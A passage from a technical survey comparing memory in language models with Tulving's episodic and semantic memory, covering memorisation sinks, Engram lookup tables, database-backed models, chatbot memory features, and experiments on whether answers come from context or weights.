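*Memorization Sinks* uses a less strict method. Most neurons stay on for every text (70% of those in the layers concerned, in the main small-scale experiment), and the rest form a pool of "sinks". Each text has an identifying number that determines which sinks are on while the model learns from it, so a repeated text gets the same sinks every time. After training, the developers switch off the whole pool.

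The shared neurons can memorise a text, but training on other texts between its repetitions partly overwrites anything specific to it. The text's own sinks are off most of the time and change less, so its details build up there. Training keeps reinforcing what many texts have in common in the shared neurons. Because any given sink is usually off, the rest of the network doesn't come to depend on it.

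Ghosal and colleagues tested this in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on one and two billion tokens of mostly web text with some repeated stories mixed in. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models still predicted new stories about as well as models with ordinary training.

Perhaps as much as half of the advantage from memorisation stayed in the shared neurons. Developers also have to recognise repeated texts during training so that each copy gets the same number. The method tolerated errors in 10% of these numbers but worked much less well when 50% were wrong. Smaller models lost more general ability.

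The sinks store the specific content of repeated texts. They don't record individual occasions, since all 128 encounters with a story use the same neurons and nothing distinguishes one from another.

A later design comes closer to Tulving's distinction. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, gave a separate set of sinks to each of about six million Wikipedia articles. Each affected layer in their model had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, and an article's title determined which 100 of the 8,000 it used. Any two articles would share, on average,

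100 × 100 ÷ 8,000 = 1.25 sinks

This lets a limited pool cover millions of articles with little overlap. To make the model "forget" an article, the researchers turn off that article's sinks and turn on the sinks of the most similar other article.

They tested the model with fill-in-the-blank questions, comparing the probabilities it gave to the right answer and to plausible wrong ones. With an article's sinks off, the model lost most of the facts found only in that article but kept those that other articles also contained. The results closely matched those of a model trained without the article. Both models even retained some facts found only in the article, apparently because they could infer them from other knowledge. Two conventional unlearning methods, which train a finished model to give the target text a lower probability, damaged the model's knowledge of facts from similar articles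 about as fast as its knowledge of facts from the target.

In another test, the researchers counted the seven Harry Potter books as one source. A conventionally treated model recovered its knowledge of the books within 10 steps of further training. The model with its Harry Potter sinks turned off relearned the books no faster than a model that had never been trained on them.

This method divides what the model learned by source, which Tulving's semantic memory doesn't record. An engineer can test whether a fact came from one article by switching off that article's sinks. A fact that appears in several articles ends up in the shared neurons and is no longer tied to any one article. This is a reasonable model of how people's general knowledge might become separate from the occasions on which they learned it.

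This is still not episodic memory. The sinks record which article the model trained on but not when, and the model trained on the articles seven times. They also hold mostly encyclopaedia facts, which are semantic by Tulving's definition even when only one article contains them.

At one billion parameters, the design matched an ordinary model on four general benchmarks. Its main drawback is that developers have to decide what counts as a source before training. Someone who later wants to remove a single paragraph, or everything about one person, may find that no set of sinks corresponds to the request. The system also needs a way to choose which sinks to turn on when a user asks a question.

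### Lookup tables inside the network

In January 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a design that sorts by phrase, rather than by an identifying number for each text as sinks do. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that ordinary models waste computation on recognising fixed expressions. They cite an analysis in which a model needed about six layers to get from "Wales" to "Diana, Princess of Wales". Their module, called Engram, looks such expressions up instead.

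At each position in a text, the program takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capitalisation. A fixed formula converts each sequence into row numbers in large tables, and the program fetches the learned numbers stored in those rows. The network then compares these numbers with its representation of the context so far and computes a value between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the fetched information to use. This helps when a phrase has several meanings or when two phrases happen to share a row.

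The lookups depend only on the text, so the program can start fetching the results before the network needs them. The tables can therefore sit in a computer's main memory instead of on the more expensive graphics chips, and a table with 100 billion parameters slowed the models by at most 2.8%.

Cheng and colleagues then switched off the tables in a trained model. The model kept 29–44% of its original performance on tests of factual knowledge and 81–93% on reading comprehension. The researchers conclude that the tables are the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

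The contrast is much sharper than with the curvature edit, but the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. The network was never trained without the tables, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch between training and testing makes the results noisier. The reserved neurons in the stories experiment showed how much a network can come to depend on a part that is always present. If a model relies on its tables to recognise names, it might fail a question about Diana without them because it can't identify her, even if the facts about her are elsewhere in the weights. Reading comprehension would suffer less, because the passage provides other clues.

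The benchmark results also fit poorly with the idea that the tables simply store facts. Compared with a model of the same total size without the tables, the Engram model scored 5.0 points higher on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but only 1.9 points higher on trivia questions and 0.2 on questions about obscure people and things. The researchers say the tables help partly by freeing the early layers for other work.

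Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, provide better evidence that such tables can hold facts. They changed facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with a similar design, by altering only the table entries. To change the employer the model gives for someone called Alex, for example, the method generates several wordings of the question "Where does Alex work?" and finds an adjustment that makes the model give the new answer to all of them. It then spreads the adjustment over the entries those wordings use, making smaller changes to entries for short or common phrases because many unrelated texts use them too.

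After 2,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the original questions and 97.0% of new paraphrases. The best competing method reached 67.1% on the paraphrases. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. After 5,000 edits, the model kept more than 96% of its original average score on six general tasks. When Cai and colleagues undid the changes belonging to one fact, the model mostly stopped giving the new answer. Undoing the same number of unrelated changes made no difference.

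This is more precise than the curvature edit, and it comes close to the removal test. But the researchers replaced facts rather than deleting them, and writing new facts into the tables doesn't establish that training had stored the old ones there.

Each entry in the tables is for a sequence of words rather than a fact, so the entry for "of Alex" is used in every statement that contains those words, whoever Alex is. About 2% of the paraphrases used none of the entries the researchers had changed for that fact, and these accounted for half of the failures on paraphrases. Most of the new mistakes on unrelated questions involved changed entries.

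Psychologists use "engram" for the physical trace of a memory, but these tables hold information about recurring phrases. The same phrase always retrieves the same entries, which don't record where or when the model encountered it, so if facts did move into the tables, they moved as semantic memory. According to Cai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next both use versions of this design.

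### Sending facts to a database

To keep a model from learning facts in its weights, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used a database of 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and 15 August 1769. Another language model marked these facts in the training text and inserted a lookup before each one.

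During training, the program left the looked-up values out of the loss, so the model learned to request Napoleon's birth date at the right moment and use the answer, but was not trained to predict the date itself. When the finished model writes a lookup, a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value into the text. When writing biographies, a model of this kind with 382 million parameters got 31.9% of its statements right. An ordinary model trained on the same text got 14.0%, and Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, got 34.0%.

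Not every fact fits into three parts, and writing out each query takes time. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both limits. Its model produces a special marker when it needs a fact, and the program uses the model's internal state at that point as the query. The database returns a short text of any form. Each lookup adds one step, and the answer takes up space in the context window. Preparation takes more work, since other models have to mark the facts in the whole training collection and write a question for each. The database has about 240 million entries for Wikipedia alone, and 2.2 billion with a large collection of web pages added.

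Feldman and colleagues blocked the model's lookups to see how much it had stored in its weights anyway. The scores below are for models with 360 million parameters trained on Wikipedia.

| Test | Ordinary model | With database | Lookups disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| Questions about obscure subjects | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| Completing factual statements | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
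| Accuracy of biographies | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Feldman and colleagues take the large drops as proof that knowledge has moved from the weights to the database. But most of the drop on trivia questions only shows that the database contains far more than a small model can memorise. The ordinary model is a fairer comparison, and it did barely better on trivia than the model with lookups disabled, though it may have known too few facts for a difference to show. The third row is stronger evidence, because there the ordinary model knew much more. So are the trivia scores from a version trained on much more text, which were 18.6 for the ordinary model and 9.2 without lookups. The biography results are evidence against the claim, since the model without lookups was more accurate than the ordinary one. Overall, training seems to have kept a good share of the facts, but not all of them, out of the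 weights.

Both kinds of database model did about as well as ordinary ones on general tests of language understanding. Removing a fact is also simple, at least if it is stored only in the database. On a benchmark about invented authors, deleting the relevant database entries left the models statistically indistinguishable from ones that had never learned about those authors.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish common from specific knowledge. That Napoleon had a mother is common knowledge and belongs in the weights, while her name and his date of birth are specific and belong in the database. This differs from Tulving's distinction even though the specific facts include dated events, because Tulving counted the death of Lavoisier as semantic, and Napoleon's birth is no different. The database in *Co-LMLM* links each entry to its source document, which satisfies the source half of the test for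 time and source. Otherwise it is a very large store of general knowledge, and it sits outside the network, where the two-store picture places records of events.

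## Context windows, conversation logs and retrieval as records of interactions

The two-store picture puts records of events outside the weights, in context windows and logs. A chatbot with a memory feature has several such stores, and its software copies information from one to the next. Each time it does, it can lose information needed for a record of the event.

### One remark, from a conversation to a later one

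Suppose that on 3 March a user asks a chatbot for a lasagne recipe and adds, "No meat, please, I've given it up until my sister's wedding in June." The software puts this message in the context window, after the developer's instructions and the earlier turns. The model can now read the whole message, including the reason and the time limit. Markers in the text show that the words came from the user, but the context window includes the date only if the software added it.

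The service also saves the wording of the message in a log, usually with the account name and a timestamp that the context window may lack. The log doesn't include the values the model computed while processing the message. Logs differ in how much of the exchange they cover, and they can hold more than the visible chat. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists the model's "thinking steps" among the data Google collects.

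Next, a program, often itself a language model, determines whether to save the remark and how to word it. According to Han and colleagues, systems that save nearly everything accumulate noise and private details, while more selective ones can miss a rare fact that matters later. The program may also receive only one side of the conversation. In September 2025 the programmer Simon Willison noted that ChatGPT's memory left out the model's own replies, and a remark like "yes, the second one" means little without the list it answered.

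A likely entry for the lasagne remark is "User is vegetarian". This omits the wedding, the time limit and the date, and it isn't quite true, since the user had only given up meat for about three months. Han and colleagues warn that this kind of abstraction can erase the source of a claim, any uncertainty about it, and conflicting versions.

To make the entry searchable, another program converts it into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A common measure of how similar two lists a and b are is

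similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Nothing in this formula refers to time. If the user mentions in July that they are eating meat again, the index may contain two contradictory entries that are about equally similar to any question about dinner. A good system therefore needs filters for time and checks for contradictions as well.

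In October the user asks what to cook for six friends. The program compares the question with the index and copies the closest entries into the new context window. The model then suggests a mushroom lasagne. If the program copied only "User is vegetarian", the context window doesn't show that the entry is seven months old or that it came from a request about one recipe. The new conversation also goes into the log, where a program may later count the lasagne as further evidence that the user is vegetarian.

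Some assistants can also search the old conversations directly. The October window might then contain the original sentence, including the wedding and the time limit, if the search finds the right passage and the program doesn't cut it off in the wrong place.

### What the context window keeps

The context window holds the exact text, but the model may not use all of it well. Language models use earlier text through components called attention heads. For each token, a head computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and the software keeps them for the rest of the session. When the model processes a new token, the head compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens and averages their values, giving more weight to the closest matches.

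In principle, every earlier token stays available this way. But *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites repeated findings that models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long text, and cautions that "visible" does not mean "usable". Some software also discards part of the stored keys and values to save space, so part of a sentence still on the user's screen may be unavailable to the model.

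These values are normally temporary. Han and colleagues count them as long-term memory only if a developer saves them and reloads them in a later session. Otherwise the next conversation starts without them, even if the log still has the text.

### Which passage came first?

In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested what a model can recover about the order of events in its context window. They used Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, with chapter numbers, dates and similar clues removed. Each question showed two 50-word passages and asked which came first.

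The researchers recruited 97 people through the reading site Goodreads, all of whom had finished the novel within the previous 30 days. They also tested two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each model received the whole novel in its context window, followed by the question.

People did little better than chance when the passages were close together and improved as the distance grew. Both models showed the same pattern and were right at least 70% of the time on widely separated passages. The smaller model's scores did not differ significantly from people's at any distance, but the larger model scored higher than people on passages 16,000 to 24,000 words apart.

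The people and the models scored similarly, but the people were remembering a book they had read days or weeks earlier, while the models had the complete text available. A person with the novel open could look up both passages and answer every question correctly. The result is therefore also evidence that models use only part of what their context windows contain.

A reader might work out the order from the plot, since a murder usually comes before its explanation. To test whether the models did this, Pink and colleagues cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled them. The models did about as well on four shuffled versions as on the original, so they didn't need the plot. They can't have relied much on copies of the novel in their training data either. The researchers did not ask people to read a shuffled novel, so human readers may depend on the plot more than the models do.

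To find the mechanism, the researchers then searched each attention head for a combination of the stored numbers that changed steadily from the beginning of a text to the end. They found these combinations using 60,000 random nouns, which have no plot, and checked them on a parliamentary transcript and the shuffled novels.

Many heads had stored some information about position. But when the passages appeared again in the question, one head in each model stood out. It directed much of its attention to where the passage had first appeared (64% in the smaller model and 39% in the larger one) and retrieved the signal for that position.

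To find out whether the models used this signal, Pink and colleagues removed it while the model was processing the two passages in the question. If o is the head's output and w is the position direction, scaled to length one, the edited output is

o′ = o − (o · w) w

which leaves everything in o except the position signal. Accuracy fell by 10–15%, to near chance. In the smaller model no other head had this effect, and strengthening the signal by a factor of 1.75 raised accuracy by up to 9%.

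Language models usually receive each token's position through a separate built-in scheme, but the signal remained when the researchers switched that scheme off. The models probably learn the signal, because an untrained model showed little sign of it. In smaller experiments, a similar head appeared in two models from other developers.

This is better evidence for calling the context window episodic than Li and Li's original argument, which relied on tokens arriving in order, because here the model recovers the order and uses it. But the order is that of the text in the window. If a program pastes in a conversation from April and then one from March, because the April one matched the question better, the signal will put April first, and only a written date can correct that.

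### When nobody asks the model to remember

Text in the context window can also influence a model that hasn't been asked to recall it. *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 short tests of this effect, 100 for each of three types. In each test, the model reads some material, then other text, and then a task that doesn't mention the material.

In the priming tests, the first text might be a vivid paragraph about the deep sea. After a technical exchange on another subject, the user might ask for three codenames for a data-compression program. A matched control test begins with a dull text instead, such as the standards for shipping containers. Another language model compares the two sets of answers and scores how strongly the sea theme shows. The control is needed because some codenames might sound nautical even without the sea paragraph, and it serves the same purpose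 as the new words in Jacoby and Dallas's experiments.

The other two types are rules and warnings. A model might learn an invented arithmetic operation from a few examples and have to apply it 15 exchanges later. Or it might see a tool fail each time a user asks to "run diagnostics". It then passes the test if it later avoids that tool or warns the user.

Qin and colleagues tested 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier. DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall score, 65.3%. Priming scores ranged only from about 42 to 52. Performance on one type didn't reliably predict performance on another. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 77% on rules but 42% on warnings. Average accuracy fell from 58% to 50% when the researchers lengthened the text between a rule and its test from about 200 tokens to 500. It hardly changed after that, even at 2,000 tokens, so distance alone doesn't seem to explain the failures.

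Five doctoral students in computer science took the same tests, and Qin and colleagues report that all of them scored 100% on all three types. The priming result is hard to interpret because the top band of the scoring scale ends at 95. It's also unclear whether a higher priming score is better. Psychologists measure priming as an effect, not a skill, and someone naming a compression program may not want the names to be influenced by earlier text about the deep sea. Models with stronger priming also tended to break more of the task's other requirements (a correlation of 0.63).

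The researchers call the behaviour "unconscious" and contrast it with explicit recall. The tests show that the later request contains no reminder, but not that the model uses a different process from the one it would use if asked directly about the paragraph, which is still in the context window. In people, the strongest evidence for separate processes comes from amnesic patients who show priming for words they can't recognise. A comparable result for a model would need a text that still influences its answers when the model can no longer report having received it.

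Qin and colleagues also added memory systems to several models. MEM1, MemAgent and MemGPT manage their own memories. For Mem0, the researchers picked out the crucial information by hand and stored it. The table shows scores before and after adding the memory systems.

| Model and added memory | Rules | Warnings | Priming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with MEM1 | 51 → 27 | 36 → 63 | 44 → 34 | 43 → 41 |
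| Qwen2.5-14B with MemAgent | 51 → 60 | 20 → 22 | 32 → 33 | 34 → 38 |
| Yi-34B with MemGPT | 50 → 44 | 16 → 25 | 31 → 35 | 32 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with Mem0 | 51 → 62 | 36 → 76 | 44 → 30 | 43 → 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with Mem0 | 76 → 77 | 70 → 70 | 50 → 75 | 65 → 74 |

Memory systems exist mainly to carry information beyond one context window. These conversations averaged only about 500 tokens, so the uneven gains are weak evidence of how well the systems do that. The Mem0 results are more informative because they show that a model can have the right record stored and still not act on it. DeepSeek-R1 had the exact link between the request and the failing tool in its memory, but it still failed 30% of the tests on warnings.

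### What deployed assistants store

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have memory features, but the companies organise them differently. The table is based on the companies' documentation from the second half of 2026: OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's privacy notice.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
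| Sources of memory | Past chats, saved memories, the user's instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail | Topics saved during chats, and searches of past chats | Stored chats, which Google's software turns into "personalized insights", and saved instructions |
| What the user can see | A general summary, and sometimes the sources for an answer | The text of each topic, and links to any past chats Claude refers to | Stored chats and saved instructions |
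| What happens if the user deletes a chat | A separate saved memory may remain | Memory entries from the chat remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise answers |

OpenAI offers two versions of memory. The older one is a list of separate items, each kept until the user deletes it. The newer one is a broad summary that the software keeps revising. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes the background process that produces this summary, called "dreaming", which has selected useful information from past chats since 2025. OpenAI tells users that the summary can leave out details that ChatGPT may still use. ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail of past chats, so OpenAI recommends a saved memory for anything ChatGPT should always remember.

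Anthropic has moved from a single memory summary to separate topics. Its older system rewrote the summary every 24 hours and removed information from deleted conversations. The newer one saves topics while the user is chatting, so if someone mentions that a deadline has moved, the new date is available in the next conversation. But the entries now remain after the chats they came from are deleted, so a user can have no conversation to check a remembered fact against.

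Claude's chat search keeps a closer connection to the original event. Claude's answer links to the past chats it refers to, and the search appears as a visible step in the current chat. The current chat's log also records the search, just as remembering leaves a new record in Tulving's account.

Gemini's memory depends more directly on the stored chats. Google tells users to delete every chat that contains something they want Gemini to forget. By default, Google deletes chats after 18 months. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, detached from the user's account.

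All three companies offer a temporary or incognito mode that adds nothing to memory, and Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health or religion unless the user allows it. A subject's absence from the memory page is therefore poor evidence that the user never discussed it.

Information can also come from other assistants. In *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, Google invites people to bring over their memories and chat history, and Anthropic has an experimental feature for importing memories. If someone transfers only the entry "User is vegetarian", the new assistant has a claim about the user but not the conversation behind it, which is in another company's log.

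### Measuring recall across sessions

Several benchmarks test whether an assistant can answer questions about earlier conversations. LoCoMo uses conversations of about 9,000 tokens spread over several sessions, and LongMemEval has 500 questions about histories of 115,000 to 1.5 million tokens. MemoryAgentBench has 2,071 questions and also tests whether a system can forget selected information.

ChatGPT's memory improved between 2025 and 2026, according to OpenAI measurements listed by Windows Report. Factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and accuracy over the long term rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. ChatGPT followed users' preferences 71.3% of the time, up from 55.3%.

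A single recall score combines several steps that can each fail:

recall = P(saved) × P(found, if saved) × P(used correctly, if found)

For example, if a system saved, found and used information correctly 94% of the time at each step, its overall score would be about 83%. A system that failed to save 17% of what it should, but found and used everything it did save, would get the same score. Choosing better what to save would be enough to fix the second system, but the first would need improvement at all three steps.

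A good score also doesn't show what kind of memory the system has. "What do I eat?" and "When did I tell you that, and why?" are both questions about a past conversation. The system can give the benchmark's expected answer to the first using only the entry "User is vegetarian", but it needs a record of the event to answer the second.

### Where the label "episodic" fails

Developers have used the term "episodic memory" for almost any store outside the weights. In an early example, *Adaptive Semiparametric Language Models* (Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and Kong, 2021) describes a design built around a search index of the model's entire training text. For every position in that text, the index holds a list of numbers representing the preceding words, and the word that came next. To predict a word, the model looks up the four most similar positions and retrieves the words that followed them.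 A number between 0 and 1 then determines how much the prediction relies on those words.

One of the texts was WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 110 million words. An index of such text holds general knowledge outside the model. The label "episodic" has some basis, since each entry comes from one particular place in the training text and is never merged with the others. But an entry doesn't include the article's title or the date the model encountered it. The database of Napoleon's birth date and millions of other facts was similar, and the researchers described its contents as knowledge.

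Like *CALMem*, some agents that He and colleagues describe keep both episodic and semantic memory outside the weights, as a history of events and a separate collection of knowledge. An investigator can therefore infer very little about which kind of information a store holds from its location outside the weights.

Zhang and colleagues report that researchers don't agree on whether a retrieved document is external memory or contextual memory. It can be both, because the program leaves the original in storage and puts a copy in the context window. An encyclopedia article on lasagne is general knowledge in both places.

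The memory entry about the user has the opposite problem. It began with an event, and a developer might well call its store episodic, but like K.C.'s knowledge of his family's cottage, it no longer describes the event. Someone reading it can't tell whether the user made one remark in March or talked about vegetarian food for years.

Some entries fit neither of Tulving's categories. One example in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* is "Always give me vegetarian recipes", which is an instruction for future conversations rather than a description of an event or a fact about the world.

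A complete log can prove that the user mentioned the wedding in March, but not that the remark affected the recipe in October. The model may have received a shortened version of the conversation, or it may have suggested mushrooms because many lasagne recipes in its training data contain them. ChatGPT can list sources under an answer, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show everything that shaped the answer. Google says Gemini sometimes displays its "Your saved info" label by mistake. To find out what a model used, investigators have to change the context or the weights and see whether the answer changes.

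### The four tests applied to outside records

The table applies the four tests to the lasagne remark in the three places where the software kept it.

| | Raw log | "User is vegetarian" | Context window in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a particular event | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps time and source | Yes, if the software records them | No | The order and the speaker, but the date only if someone wrote it in |
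| A single exposure is enough | Yes | Yes, if the program chooses to save it | Yes |
| Removable without harm to general knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the three, only the raw log can pass every test in full, and without dates or names it would fail the second.

The entry fails the first two tests, so by Tulving's 1972 definition it is semantic memory, even though it is outside the weights and came from a conversation. It fails because of how the program wrote it. An entry such as "On 3 March the user said they had given up meat until a wedding in June", with a link to the chat, would pass all four tests. But it would take up more space in the context window each time a program retrieved it, so developers have a reason to prefer the shorter version.

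The context window easily passes the first and third tests, but it holds whatever the software puts in it. In October, the same user's window might contain the three-word entry, an article about mushrooms and the new request, and only the request would be a record of an event.

Removing the remark in any of the three cases leaves the model's general knowledge unchanged, because the weights stay the same. Removing every trace of the remark is harder. If the software deletes it from an open conversation, it must also reprocess the later text, because the model computed that text's keys and values from a context that included the remark. Even then, the chatbot's reply, which offers a lasagne without meat, would still reveal the information. Deleting the log can leave the memory entry in place. Deleting the memory entry may not be enough either, because ChatGPT may create new memories from the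 remaining chats if a user turns the memory feature off and later turns it on again.

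## Whether an answer came from the weights or from the context

A model combines its context with its learned knowledge before it chooses each word. A record of a conversation in the context therefore doesn't show whether the model used that record, and the finished text doesn't show how much came from each source.

### How the two sources combine

Suppose a document in the context window says that the capital of France is Lyon, and the user asks what the capital is. Some attention heads copy "Lyon" from the document, while other parts of the network supply "Paris", which the model learned in training. Much of this knowledge comes from the feed-forward layers, which process each token's numbers separately after attention has moved information between tokens. Attention heads can supply learned facts too. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024)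 describes one that could map some countries to their capitals by itself.

Each component adds its output to a running list of numbers. As Yu, Merullo and Pavlick explain in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), the final list is the sum of everything the components added. The model converts it into a score for each possible next word, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If only two words have a realistic chance,

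P(Lyon) = e^(score of Lyon) / (e^(score of Lyon) + e^(score of Paris))

If the context gives "Lyon" a score of 3 and the weights give "Paris" a score of 2, the probability of "Lyon" is 0.73. Scores of 1 and 0 also give 0.73, because only the difference between them matters. The probability is therefore the same whether the weights support "Paris", as in the first case, or give it no support, as in the second.

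The sources are even harder to separate when they agree. If the document correctly gives Paris, that answer could score 5 because the context contributes 3 and the weights 2, or because the weights contribute all 5.

These sums are a simplification. Later layers take the output of earlier layers as input, so a document can change what the weights contribute. The model also uses its weights to copy from the document, so no answer comes from the context alone.

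Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, studied cases where the sources agree. They gave nine models up to 50 short statements from a Wikipedia article and asked about its subject. With longer contexts, about 70% of the sentences in the replies followed from the supplied statements, and the researchers attributed the other 30% to the weights. But the models probably knew many of the supplied facts already, since their replies without any statements were very similar to the articles. Some of the 70% may therefore have come from the weights too.

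### When the text contradicts the weights

Researchers can more easily tell whether an answer came from the weights or the context when the two contain conflicting information. If a model has learned that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and a document in its context says London, the answer shows which source had more influence, but not how much more.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two early experiments with very different results. In a 2021 study, models kept their learned answers about 47% of the time, while in a 2024 study they adopted the document's answer about 96% of the time. The 2021 study swapped a name in an existing passage, which could leave details that fit only the original name. The 2024 study used passages written to support the new answer.

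Yu and her colleagues paired countries with wrong capitals in 62,992 prompts. The models were more likely to give the real capital if the country appeared often in the training data, and less likely to use the wrong one if it was a well-known city. Larger models gave the learned answer more often, although the largest one tested had only 2.8 billion parameters.

Jeripity Venkata tested five more recent models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each model first answered without a document. It then received a one-sentence document with a wrong answer, either alone or after a conversation in which the model had already answered. Jeripity Venkata also ran a test on 100 of the questions, telling the models to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often the models followed the document, in percent.

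| Model | Document alone | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, well-known subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 95 | 72 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 95 | 71 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 64 | 43 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 85 | 54 | 51 |

The instruction made the most difference for the first three models. When told to use only the document, all five followed it almost every time. DeepSeek's figures after answering are lower partly because it hedged, giving neither answer in about a quarter of those trials.

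The middle columns are harder to interpret because the model's first answer was still in the context window. A model that stuck to that answer may have been relying on the earlier text instead of drawing on its weights again. But the earlier answer was there for both obscure and well-known subjects, so it doesn't explain why most of the models resisted more on well-known ones. That difference is better evidence that the weights mattered.

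Popularity may not be the best predictor for every kind of fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context was least likely to change models' answers about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Unfortunately, models most need up-to-date documents for facts that change. Jeripity Venkata found no similar effect using the number of edits to each subject's database entry, but edits to a film's entry don't change who directed it.

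The wording of a claim in the context also affects whether a model follows it. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave small open-weight models false claims, worded either as definite ("The grass is definitely purple") or as unverified rumours. On questions about colours, one model followed the definite claims 90% of the time and the rumours 14%.

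### Changing the balance inside the model

Yu and colleagues looked for attention heads that favour each source by calculating how much each head raised the score of the learned capital compared with the one in the text. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they found a "memory head" that favoured learned capitals. When they multiplied its contribution by −0.7, the share of answers taken from the text rose from 26% to 86%, and the share of learned answers fell from 43% to 4%.

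Pushing the model towards learned answers was much harder. Strengthening the memory head raised their share only to 50%. The head also seemed to specialise in geography. When the researchers made the same changes on a dataset covering other subjects, both kinds of answer became less common. As with ablations, a strong effect on capitals doesn't prove that the model stores them in that head.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a more general control. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to follow or ignore a document on request. Then they searched for a single direction in its internal state that carried the request. If h is the state at layer 16 and u is this direction, scaled to length one, the edited state is

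h′ = h − (h · u) u + c u

This removes the existing value along u, as Pink and colleagues did with the position signal, and then sets it to c. The researchers used c = 6 to make the model follow the document and c = −6 to make it use what it had learned. They counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer in both modes. The edit alone achieved this for 83% of questions, compared with 95% for a written instruction. The same direction worked in the model without the extra fine-tuning, and the researchers found similar directions in two other model families.

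An edit like this shows that a direction can control the choice, but not that the model normally uses it. Shih and colleagues tested this by taking two versions of a prompt, one with a definite claim and one with a rumour, and swapping their values along an "authority" direction. The swap reproduced 68% of the difference in behaviour in a Qwen model, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model. Swapping values along random directions had almost no effect. But a direction found with questions about colours reproduced only 9% of the difference on questions about what objects are made of, while one found with the materials questions reproduced 57%. So the models don't seem to have one control for choosing between context and weights that works for every kind of question.

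None of these interventions shows a double dissociation. When the text and the weights support different answers, making one answer less likely tends to make the other more likely, so a single process can produce both changes. The direction that Minder and colleagues found produces both.

A proper test would need two tasks, such as recalling facts without a document and reading invented facts that the model can't have learned. Minder and colleagues found that learned answers and answers from the text entered the computation at partly different layers, which suggests distinct mechanisms, but both depended on layer 24. The curvature edit comes closer to half of a double dissociation. Even a complete double dissociation, though, would separate two sources of information, not Tulving's two kinds of memory.

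### Detecting the source from the model's internal state

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) avoided conflicts by making only one source available at a time. If a model already knew a name, they deleted it from a Wikipedia passage, so the model had to recall it. If the model didn't know the name, they left it in the passage for the model to copy. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two cases using the model's internal state. It scored up to 0.96 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording can't explain most of the result.

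However, the model knew all of the recalled names and none of the copied ones, so the classifier may have detected familiarity as well as source. The design also leaves out the common case in which the document contains a fact the model already knows.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) deals with that case by giving models documents from their own training data and comparing their internal states on these documents with their states on new ones. An average difference between the two groups can show that previous training affected the computation, but not whether any particular answer came from the weights.

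### Asking the model where its answer came from

A user could ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how four open-weight models respond to that question. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?", and then reported whether its answer came from the context or from its own knowledge. The expected report was "context" if the document stated that the capital was Paris, and "knowledge" if the document was about snow.

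To test whether a model checks the document again before reporting where its answer came from, the researchers removed or replaced the document after the model had answered. They left unchanged the keys and values stored while the model processed the question and answer. The reports never changed, even though the models could quote the replacement document when asked.

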